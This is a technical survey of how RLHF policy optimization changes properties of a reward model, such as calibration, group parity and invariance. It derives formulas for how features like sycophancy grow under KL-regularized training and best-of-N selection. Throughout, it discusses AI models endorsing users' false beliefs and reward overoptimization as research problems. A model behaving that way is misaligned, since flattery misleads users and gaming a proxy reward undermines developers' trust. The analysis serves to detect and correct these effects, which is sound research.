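# Whether constraints satisfied by a reward model survive policy optimization

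## What it means for a reward model to satisfy a constraint

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. They then collect comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns a single numerical score to any prompt and answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores.

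Researchers often test a reward model for more than accuracy. They may check that its scores match the frequencies of real choices, that it works equally well for different groups of people, or that it ignores irrelevant features such as length. Whether a language model trained on those scores has the same properties depends on the mathematics of policy optimization and on which answers the researchers used in their tests.

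### From comparisons to a trained policy

The policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution: for each prompt x, it gives every possible answer y a probability π(y|x). The reference policy is the same model before the last stage. The reward model supplies a score r(x, y), and the usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

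$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers y to y′. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 0.2 gives 55%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no prediction (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

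The last stage maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. The weight β sets the price of moving, so a small β means strong optimization. (Some papers, among them Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for the inverse.) The problem has an exact solution, the KL-optimal policy:

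$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that π\* is the unique optimum by rewriting the objective at a given prompt, for any candidate policy q, as β log Z(x) − β KL(q‖π\*). The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when q is π\*. Real training runs only approximate this optimum. Physicists know the form of π\* as the Boltzmann distribution. Control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

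The value of β strongly affects how much the optimized policy favors the better answer. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, and the better one scores 0.2 higher. The formula multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(0.2/β). At β = 1, the factor is 1.22 and the better answer gets 55% of the probability. At β = 0.1, the factor is 7.4 and the share is 88%. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses an even lower default of 0.05 in its experiments, which would give 98%. Reward models differ in the scale of their scores, so the effect of a given β depends on that scale.

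Best-of-N selection uses the same scores without further training. It draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. In the example, it returns the better answer unless all N draws produce the worse one, which means 75% of the time with two draws and 94% with four. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, whereas the KL-optimal policy also depends on the size of the differences between them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still lead to different policies, and that no test of ranking accuracy will reveal the difference.

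### Calibration, group parity and invariance

A reward model is calibrated when its probabilities match what people choose. Among all the pairs where it gives the first answer an 80% chance, people should pick the first answer 80% of the time. The common measure of calibration, which *RewardUQ* (2026) also uses, is the expected calibration error (ECE). Pairs are sorted into bins by predicted probability, and ECE is the average across bins of the gap between the average prediction and how often people actually picked the first answer.

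*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) notes that if the tester always lists the preferred answer first, "first" is always the correct label, so only a model that is certain and right every time can reach zero error. *RewardUQ* avoids this by entering each pair in both orders.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies a similar test to scores for single answers. It groups the scores into bad, normal and good, and compares them with verified labels on RewardBench, a public set of prompts and answers for testing reward models. The error is 26.7% for a baseline model and 5.2% for the best variant. *InfAlign* (2024) uses "calibrated" for a different property, where a score equals the answer's rank among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. This rank doesn't measure how often people agree with it.

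Group parity means that some statistic is equal across groups of people. A reward model can satisfy parity on one statistic and fail it on another, so a claim of parity is meaningless unless it names the statistic. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compares the average score for each demographic group and reports statistically significant gaps in every reward model it tests. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the probability that the reward model gives to the answer a person preferred. Its version of demographic parity requires the average of this probability to be equal across groups. If the average is 0.75 for men's choices and 0.68 for women's, the gap is 0.07. Its version of equalized odds makes the same comparison separately for pairs that the model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks incorrectly. A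 third definition compares the averages within each level of an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

A reward model is invariant if its score does not change when the prompt or answer is altered in a way that should not matter. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga et al., 2025) formalizes this as roughly equal scores for inputs with the same meaning. For example, it rewords "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" as "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", and changes the answer "Dolphin and shark" to "Shark and dolphin". Because a change of style can justify a slightly different score, the paper mostly checks whether the better answer still outranks the worse one. Leading reward models often fail even this weaker test. On mathematics problems in RewardBench, the correct answers all put the result in a box and the wrong ones all put it under a heading. Swapping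 the two formats lowered ranking accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%.

### A function and a distribution together

Each of these tests averages over a set of prompts and answers, called the audit distribution. A scoring function that passes on one audit distribution can therefore fail on another.

Suppose a reward model ignores length up to 400 words and then adds 0.1 for every further 100 words. If all the answers in the audit are shorter than 400 words, the reward model passes a test of indifference to length. But an 800-word answer earns a bonus of 0.4, which multiplies its odds by about 55 at β = 0.1. If the reference policy writes such answers now and then, the optimized policy will write them often. Lamparth and colleagues describe the general problem using linear reliance, the coefficients of the best linear prediction of the score from features such as length. These coefficients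 depend on the reward, the features and the distribution, so they generally change when the distribution does.

An invariance that holds for every possible input is an exception, since it holds under any distribution. A developer can build in such an invariance, for instance by stripping all formatting before the reward model scores an answer, but cannot establish it by testing a sample of answers.

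Optimization changes the distribution of answers unless the reward model gives every answer to a prompt the same score. In the closed form, probability moves towards high-scoring answers, including those whose scores are too high by mistake. Ackermann and colleagues analyse how this shift affects the reward model's fit. Developers usually fit the reward model to comparisons between answers from the starting policy. With unlimited data, they would obtain the best available approximation to human judgement on those answers. After the policy has moved, different parameters would generally fit the new answers better, and more comparisons from the starting policy would not close the gap. The argument assumes that no parameters reproduce human judgement exactly, which is safe to assume for real reward models. The best-known symptom is overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while true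 quality stalls or falls.

### Two questions about the trained policy

One question is whether the reward model still satisfies the constraint on answers that the optimized policy produces. Researchers test this by collecting those answers, obtaining human judgements where the constraint needs them, and repeating the original test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the original test answers and on the policy's answers.

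The other question is whether the policy's behaviour has the corresponding property. For calibration, that could mean the policy's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For group parity, it could mean people in different groups get a certain kind of answer equally often. For invariance, it could mean rewording a prompt does not change the distribution of answers.

The answer to the first question can be yes while the answer to the second is no. Suppose people in groups A and B ask for career advice, and every answer is either ambitious or cautious. The reference policy gives ambitious advice to 70% of group A and 40% of group B. The reward model scores each kind of answer identically for the two groups, so it satisfies parity of scores for each kind of answer on any distribution. If it also scores ambitious and cautious advice equally, optimization doesn't change the policy, and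 the gap of 30 percentage points remains at every β. If it scores ambitious advice 0.2 higher in both groups, the closed form gives the following.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70% | 40% | 30 | 3.5 |
| β = 1 | 74% | 45% | 29 | 3.5 |
| β = 0.1 | 95% | 83% | 11 | 3.5 |

The gap comes from the reference policy, and an even-handed reward has no term that would remove it. Choi and colleagues note that a large β preserves the reference policy's bias. In this example, a small β does not reliably remove it either. As β shrinks, the gap in percentage points narrows only because both groups approach 100%, and the odds ratio between them does not change.

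Conversely, a reward model's scores can violate a constraint without affecting the policy's behaviour. Adding one point to every answer that group A receives would make the reward model fail a test of equal average scores, but the policy would not change, because the extra point cancels within each prompt.

To tell whether a constraint carries over, weakens or grows stronger, we need a measure of its violation, such as the ECE or a gap between groups. For the reward model, we compare the violation on the audit distribution with the violation on the policy's answers. If an ECE of 5% stays at 5%, within sampling error, calibration has carried over. If it rises to 15%, calibration has weakened, and if it falls to 2%, calibration has grown stronger. For the policy's behaviour, the natural baseline is the reference policy, measured on the same prompts. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy,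 the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, by comparing its average rate before and after optimization. The result can depend on the measure chosen. In the career example, parity grows stronger when the gap is measured in percentage points but doesn't change when it is measured in odds.

Audits usually take place before training, when the answers that matter, those of the trained policy, do not yet exist. This is partly because collecting new human comparisons for each new version of the policy is slow and expensive, and partly out of habit. Every reward-model benchmark that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed uses only a fixed audit distribution. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports accuracy separately for a public dataset and for the initial policy's own answers. It calls the second figure "on-policy", but training moves the policy away from those answers too. Good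 results on a fixed set can be misleading. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

Auditors who check a reward model early also have to set a tolerance without knowing β, which someone else will choose later. Depending on β, an unwarranted reward difference of 0.2 between two equally good answers may lead the policy to favor one over the other by 55 to 45 or by 88 to 12.

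## How optimization changes the frequency of any feature of the answers

Many questions about a trained policy are about how often it does something, such as endorse a user's mistake. For the KL-optimal policy, this frequency has an exact formula that depends only on the reference policy, the reward scores and β.

### The covariance identity

Let g(x, y) equal 1 when an answer has some feature and 0 when it does not. The average of g over the reference policy's answers to a prompt is the feature's frequency before optimization. The KL-optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β)/Z(x), so the new frequency is the reference average of g·exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). The normalizer Z(x) is itself the reference average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the old frequency from the new one leaves, over Z(x), the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is a covariance:

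$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Shapira and colleagues begin their account of sycophancy by proving this identity, but it holds at every β for any bounded quantity computed from a prompt and an answer. A feature becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with exp(r/β) among the reference policy's answers. The reward model need not respond to the feature itself. If raters like a confident tone, and the answers that agree with the user happen to be the confident ones, agreement will become more common even though nobody rewarded it.

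For a yes/no feature the covariance simplifies. Let p be the feature's frequency under the reference policy. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over reference answers that have the feature, and m₀ the average over those that lack it. (Statisticians call these exponential moments.) Then

$$\text{change in frequency}=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Optimization multiplies the odds of the feature by m₁/m₀, so the feature becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀ and less common if m₁ is smaller.

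The factor p(1−p) is largest at p = 50% and vanishes at 0 and 100%. Shapira and colleagues infer that a reference policy that is confident in its factual answers, whatever the user believes, will show almost no amplification. That is right when m₁/m₀ is moderate, but strong optimization can make this ratio very large. Suppose a feature appears in 1% of reference answers and receives a reward bonus of 0.4. At β = 0.1 its odds grow by a factor of about 55, so it appears in 36% of answers, even though p(1−p) is only 0.01. A low frequency in the reference policy rules out large amplification at every β only if that frequency is zero.

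### Averages under weak pressure, tails under strong pressure

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the change in a feature's frequency is close to the feature's covariance with the reward, divided by β. For a yes/no feature, this covariance is p(1−p) times the difference in mean score between answers with the feature and answers without it. An auditor who knows which group has the higher mean score therefore knows whether weak optimization will make the feature more or less common.

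This rule no longer holds under stronger pressure. Shapira and colleagues also show that, as 1/β rises, a feature's frequency changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the feature and the reward under the current policy. That policy starts as the reference policy but later produces mostly high-scoring answers, and a rare kind of answer with very high scores can dominate the average.

Their counterexample has a few correcting answers with exceptionally high scores, so strong optimization favors correction. The reverse case, where a few agreeing answers have exceptionally high scores, is more worrying. Suppose the user holds a false belief, and 40% of the reference policy's answers agree with it. Every correcting answer scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95% score 0 and 5%, perhaps the most charming, score 3. The mean score is 1 for correction and 0.15 for agreement, so the reward model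 appears to firmly discourage sycophancy.

| β | m₁ (agreeing) | m₀ (correcting) | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.65 | 32% |
| 1 | 1.95 | 2.72 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 21.1 | 7.39 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 163,000 | 148 | 99.9% |

As β increases, agreement first falls to a minimum of about 31%. It then rises, returning to 40% at β = 0.74 and climbing towards 100% after that, even though the reward model stays the same.

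Checking averages cannot rule this out, because the upper tails can differ even when mean scores are equal across groups or the average error is small. Real scores do have uneven tails. For three prompts that Shapira and colleagues plot, the scores of agreeing and correcting answers are skewed to varying degrees. Their paper does not report a case in which the direction reversed in practice.

Win rates are a still weaker guide. If human choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data, the gap in mean scores equals the average log-odds that people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. A few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins in that average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.4 above every correction, and the tenth scores 4 below. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its mean score is 0.04 lower. The mean gap predicts that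 agreement will become less common, and it does as long as β stays above about 20. But at β = 1, optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.34. When the gap in means is close to zero, its sign may predict the direction of change only when optimization pressure is too weak to be of practical interest.

### Selecting the best of N answers

Best-of-N selection responds only to the ranking of scores, so quantiles take the place of exponentials. Let U(y) be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than y. A given draw wins if the other N−1 draws all score no higher, which happens with probability U(y) to the power N−1, and any of the N draws can be the winner. Best-of-N therefore multiplies each answer's probability by N·U(y)^(N−1), and the same algebra as before gives

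$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\;U^{N-1}\big)$$

As Shapira and colleagues point out, this describes the selection procedure exactly, whereas training only approximates the KL-optimal policy. However, the proof assumes that the N draws have a unique winner. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some rewards, such as the share of test cases a program passes, produce ties, and that quantile formulas are then only approximate. The approximation can be poor enough to give impossible values. With two equally likely answers and four draws, the covariance formula gives the better answer a frequency of 138%.

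*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that accounts for repeated draws of the same answer. The probability that best-of-N returns a particular answer is F^N − G^N, where F is the share of reference answers that score no higher than it and G is the share that score strictly lower. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and N = 4, best-of-N returns the higher-scoring one with probability 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%.

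The same reasoning applies to groups of answers with equal scores, such as those in the reversal example. There, 38% of reference answers agree with the user and score 0, 60% correct the user and score 1, and 2% agree and score 3. Best-of-N returns an agreeing answer if every draw scores 0 or at least one scores 3.

| N | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 8 | 15% |
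| 16 | 28% |
| 32 | 48% |
| 64 | 73% |

Selection cuts sycophancy by more than half at N = 8 but raises it above the no-selection level at N = 32, so a tester who stopped at N = 8 would miss the increase.

Researchers often use best-of-N as a low-compute substitute for training. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) supports this by proving, in an idealized setting, that the best-of-N distribution comes close to the KL-constrained optimum as the answers get longer and N grows with them. At small N the two can differ substantially. In the example, best-of-N lowers agreement to 10%, which the KL-optimal policy doesn't reach at any β, because four draws usually include a correction and seldom include one of the rare top-scoring answers.

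### Tests on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public set of prompts for measuring sycophancy. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others the user objects to the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user's position, and 64 correcting answers by instructing it to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

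Correction had the higher mean score for most prompts, but agreement did for roughly 30–40%. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all the reward models, including the larger ones. Optimization could still raise sycophancy overall, because the total change depends on the size of each prompt's covariance as well as its sign. A minority of prompts can outweigh the majority if their score gaps are large and the reference policy often gives both kinds of answer.

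The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A gap measured on one model's scripted answers therefore predicted whether selection would make another model's spontaneous answers more or less sycophantic. This is the useful finding, since the covariance identity is a theorem and doesn't need experimental confirmation. An auditor could therefore measure the gap before the policy exists.

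The design has weaknesses, some of which the paper acknowledges. The instruction to support the user probably also makes answers warmer and less hedged, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may reflect style. The covariance in the identity is taken over the natural mix of answers, which differs from the 64–64 split. And some prompts contain no false belief to correct. One, which the paper shows as a random example, asks for the model's favorite color.

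Evidence from actual training is more limited. Shapira and colleagues compared a public supervised model with a version of it further trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and found that the PPO version was more sycophantic. But they compared only one pair of models, and the result doesn't show that the reward gaps measured earlier caused the increase.

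Other studies find that optimization can make a feature either more or less common. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) optimized against the reward model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude 2. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 draws made the policy less likely to repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. During reinforcement learning against the same reward model, that behavior became more common. The two procedures started from different policies, and the reinforcement learning used its own mix of prompts. Since the covariance depends on both the reference policy and the prompt, the same reward model can make a feature more common in one setup and less common in another. The paper leaves the interaction between reward model and algorithm to later work.

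Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 models from successive stages of five open training lineages. They asked multiple-choice questions and met correct answers with a bare objection. Models that had only been through pretraining mostly kept their answers, but models already gave way after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference optimization. The next stage, direct preference optimization, fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. It lowered the rate of giving way in the Tülu-3 models and raised it in the OLMo-2 models. Much of the sycophancy in a finished assistant may therefore come from the reference policy, and the identity describes only how optimization changes it from that starting point.

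Their results also qualify the claim that a confident reference policy is safe. When the user replied by naming a wrong alternative, the OLMo-2 models switched to it at every post-training stage, even on the questions where they had been most certain. The p in the formula is the rate of agreement given the whole prompt, including the user's objection, so a model's certainty before the objection can be a poor predictor of p.

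The size of the effect in deployed systems is unknown. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strain on the people who compare answers could affect the policy by the same route, but also leave the size of that effect to future measurement.

### A penalty that holds a feature in place

The yes/no formula shows how to stop a feature from growing. Subtract a fixed amount λ from the score of every answer that has it. This multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/β) and leaves m₀ alone. The frequency stays at p when the two are equal, which gives

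$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\;\beta\,\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, the feature is becoming less common and needs no penalty. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction is the smallest possible, meaning that the corrected policy has the lowest KL divergence from the uncorrected optimum among all policies that agree with the user no more often than the reference policy does. This is because the penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing answer by the same amount. It changes the split between agreeing and correcting answers but not the relative probabilities within either group, so the policy keeps the rest of what it learned from the reward model.

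The right λ depends on β. In the reversal example, it is 0 at β = 1, 0.53 at β = 0.5, and 1.40 at β = 0.2. A developer who fixed λ at 0.53 and then trained at β = 0.2 would get 98% agreement.

Optimization can also change the kind of agreeing answers a policy gives even when their frequency is held constant. At β = 0.5, the corrected policy agrees 40% of the time, just as the reference policy does. But high-scoring answers make up 95% of its agreeing answers, up from 5% for the reference policy. If those answers score well because they are persuasive, users may be worse off even though the rate of sycophancy is the same.

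Computing a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not generalize to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single λ for all prompts where the user holds a false belief. This λ keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, though the rate can still rise on some prompts as long as it falls on others.

Either version needs a detector, such as a language model judge or a small trained classifier, to tell whether an answer agrees with the user. Detector errors that look minor in a test can undo the correction. Suppose 30% of reference answers agree, and agreement adds 0.5 to the reward. At β = 0.1, optimization without a penalty raises agreement to 98%. With a perfect detector, a penalty of λ = 0.5 keeps it at 30%. If the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, the missed answers keep their full advantage, and agreement rises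 to 87%. Shapira and colleagues expect such misses, since an answer can endorse a belief through selective framing without stating agreement, and they warn that optimization may exploit a detector's systematic errors.

They did not test the correction in training. The nearest evidence comes from *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024). Papadatos and Freedman's detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier of the reward model's internal activations. They subtracted its output from the reward and used best-of-N with up to 32 draws to choose feedback on 300 poems. With the reward model UltraRM, selecting on the original reward made the feedback depend more on whether the user liked the poem, while selecting on the penalized reward made it depend less. They set the size of the penalty by comparing the spread of the two scores, not by the formula for λ,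 and they did no reinforcement learning. Their result supports penalizing a detected feature, but it is still unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

### A ceiling for every feature

All of these calculations require the reward scores. A cruder bound, Pinsker's inequality, needs only the KL divergence. For any event E, such as "the answer agrees with the user", and any policy π,

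$$\big|\,P_{\pi}(E)-P_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(E)\,\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

If 5% of the reference policy's answers are sycophantic and the optimized policy's KL divergence from it is 0.02 nats, at most 15% of the optimized policy's answers can be sycophantic. This holds however flawed the reward model is. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) applies the same inequality to quantities other than probabilities, for which the largest possible change in the average grows in proportion to the quantity's range.

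The bound stops being useful at 2 nats, where it reaches 1 and no longer rules out any change. It also applies to each prompt separately. Averaging over prompts gives a valid bound on the average change, but an average of 0.02 nats could mean that one prompt in a hundred moved by 2 nats and the rest did not move.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence for best-of-N is at most log N − (N−1)/N, a formula researchers had long used as its exact value. The bound is sometimes very loose. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The bound is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that N draws almost never repeat one. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound under weaker assumptions and also directly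 bounds how much any event's probability can change.

| N | KL at most (nats) | Ceiling from Pinsker | Mroueh's direct ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 3.17 | none | 0.92 |

The direct ceiling comes from the feature that would gain the most, which is one that coincides with scoring above some quantile t. Best-of-N raises its frequency from 1 − t to 1 − t^N, a gain of t − t^N, and the t that maximizes this gain gives the values in the table. At N = 4 the feature is "scores in the top 37%", and its frequency rises from 37% to 84%. Because this feature reaches the ceiling, no lower ceiling can hold for all features and all reward models.

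For rare features, a simpler argument gives a much lower limit under best-of-N. Best-of-N can return an answer with the feature only if at least one of the N draws has it, so a feature with frequency p in the reference answers cannot exceed a frequency of 1 − (1−p)^N. A feature found in 1% of reference answers can reach at most 4% with four draws, 15% with 16 and 47% with 64. This limit does not apply to the KL-optimal policy. If the highest and lowest scores for a prompt differ by D, that policy can multiply a feature's odds by at most exp(D/β), which is about 22,000 when D = 1 and β = 0.1.

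## When a calibrated reward model stays calibrated on the policy's answers

Optimization makes high-scoring answers more common, so a reward model's errors on those answers matter more after training. But if the scores are calibrated separately for each prompt and the policy favors answers based only on their scores, optimization does not affect calibration.

### Why reweighting by score preserves calibration

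Suppose that, for a single prompt x, the score s(x, y) is meant to be the probability that answer y is correct. Let R equal 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The scores are calibrated under the reference policy if, for every value v, a fraction v of that policy's answers to x with score v are correct.

Now let a new policy multiply each answer's probability by a weight w that depends on the answer only through its score. All answers with score v get the same factor w(v), which cancels:

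$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R\mid s=v,\,x]=\frac{\sum_{y:\,s(x,y)=v} w(v)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)}{\sum_{y:\,s(x,y)=v} w(v)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[R\mid s=v,\,x]=v$$

The KL-optimal policy has this form, with w(s) = exp(s/β)/Z(x), because Z(x) is constant for a given prompt. Best-of-N also has this form if it breaks ties at random. Its chance of returning an answer with score v depends only on where v falls in the distribution of scores under the reference policy, and random tie-breaking divides that chance among the answers with that score in proportion to their reference probabilities.

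The policy's average score on the prompt therefore equals its average true reward at every β and every N. Any gain in proxy reward is an equal gain in true reward, so overoptimization cannot occur. This result applies only to the reward model's scores and does not imply that the policy's own stated confidence is calibrated.

### What the proof needs

The scores must be calibrated at every value, including values that are rare before optimization. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers get the highest score, 0.95, but only 45% of those are correct, while all lower scores are perfectly calibrated. The ECE on the reference policy's answers is half a percentage point, small enough to pass almost any audit. Best-of-64 returns one of the top-scoring answers 47% of the time, which raises the ECE to 24 points even though the error at 0.95 is still 50 points.

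Calibration within bins is not enough either. Suppose half the answers in a bin score 0.8 and are correct 90% of the time, while the other half score 0.9 and are correct 80% of the time. The bin's average score is 0.85 and its accuracy is 85%, so it is calibrated. At β = 0.05, the KL-optimal policy puts most of the bin's probability on the answers scoring 0.9, so the average score rises to 0.89 and the accuracy falls to 81%.

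For reward models trained on comparisons, auditors usually test the predicted probability that one answer beats another, which depends on the difference between the two rewards. But the KL-optimal policy weights a pair by exp((r + r′)/β), which depends on their sum. If the model's predictions are right only on average across pairs with the same difference, it can become miscalibrated as high-scoring pairs become more common. Calibration on pairs survives only if the predictions are right for each combination of the two rewards.

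Training must also change the probabilities of answers only according to their scores. Suppose half of the answers scoring 0.8 are short and correct 70% of the time, and the other half are long and correct 90% of the time. If developers add a length penalty during training, the policy will favor the short answers, and the share of answers scoring 0.8 that are correct will fall toward 70%. Reinforcement learning can also shift probability between answers with equal scores by accident. It can also produce kinds of answers that the reference policy almost never gives, so an audit of the reference policy's answers contains little or no evidence about them.

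### Calibration on average over prompts

Checking calibration prompt by prompt requires many labels. Fifty labelled answers at one score level leave a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and a developer would need fifty for every score level on every prompt. Most audits therefore pool answers across prompts, and pooled calibration can fail even if everything else in the proof holds.

Consider two equally common prompts. On prompt A, 90% of the reference policy's answers score 0.8, and 85% of those are correct. On prompt B, only 10% score 0.8, and 35% of those are correct. All other answers score 0.2, and 20% of those are correct. Prompt A supplies 90% of the answers that score 0.8, so 80% of the answers with that score are correct across both prompts, and the reward model is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. The KL-optimal policy gives the following results:

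| | Answers to A scoring 0.8 | Answers to B scoring 0.8 | Correct among answers scoring 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| β = 1 | 94% | 17% | 77% |
| β = 0.3 | 99% | 45% | 69% |
| β = 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 60% |

Best-of-N has the same effect, with 72% correct at N = 4 and 63% at N = 16. The percentage changes because prompt B now supplies half of the answers scoring 0.8, up from a tenth, even though no individual answer has become better or worse. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), which studies how to estimate the frequency of a category from a classifier's scores, makes the general point that a stable relation between inputs and true labels does not guarantee a stable relation between scores and labels.

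The direction of the error depends on which prompts the reward model is overconfident on. Optimization increases the share of high-scoring answers most on prompts where they were rare, which tend to be the hard ones. If the reward model is overconfident on hard prompts, as in the example, its scores become too high overall, and if it is underconfident on them, its scores become too low.

Pooled calibration survives optimization if the scores are calibrated within each group of prompts that share the same Z(x), which is a weaker condition than calibration on every prompt. This is enough because, among answers with the same score, the KL-optimal weight exp(s/β)/Z(x) varies only with Z(x). In the example, at β = 0.3, Z(x) is 13.1 for prompt A and 3.2 for prompt B, so an auditor who grouped prompts by Z(x) would find the problem.

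### Multiaccuracy and reweighted audits

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, study a related condition for predictions that must hold up in populations other than the one that supplied the data. Researchers call it multiaccuracy. (The paper itself uses the name of a stronger condition, multicalibration.) In the notation used here, it requires

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[c(x,y)\,(R-s(x,y))\big]\Big|\le\alpha\qquad\text{for every } c \text{ in a chosen class } C$$

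Each function c in C assigns weights to prompts and answers, and the condition holds when the prediction errors nearly cancel under every one of these weightings. Kim and colleagues prove that if C contains the ratio of the new population's probabilities to the old one's, then the average prediction in the new population is within α of the true average. If C contains only an approximation to the ratio, the bound grows with the approximation error. The proof works because an average over the new population equals an average over the old one weighted by this ratio.

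For a KL-optimal policy, the ratio is exp(r/β)/Z(x). An auditor with labelled answers from the reference policy can therefore compute the weighted average error before any training, for each β a developer might choose. In the example with prompts A and B, the average score matches the average accuracy under the reference policy. From the weighted errors, the auditor would predict that under the optimized policy the average score will exceed the accuracy by 1 point at β = 1, by 8 points at β = 0.3 and by 20 points at β = 0.1.

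Multiaccuracy guarantees only that the overall average is correct, so scores of 0.6 could be too low and scores of 0.9 too high. Kim and colleagues note that multicalibration is stronger because it also requires the errors to cancel at each predicted score. Reweighting is also unreliable under strong optimization. If one answer in a thousand will receive most of the weight, a sample of a thousand labelled answers contains about one such answer.

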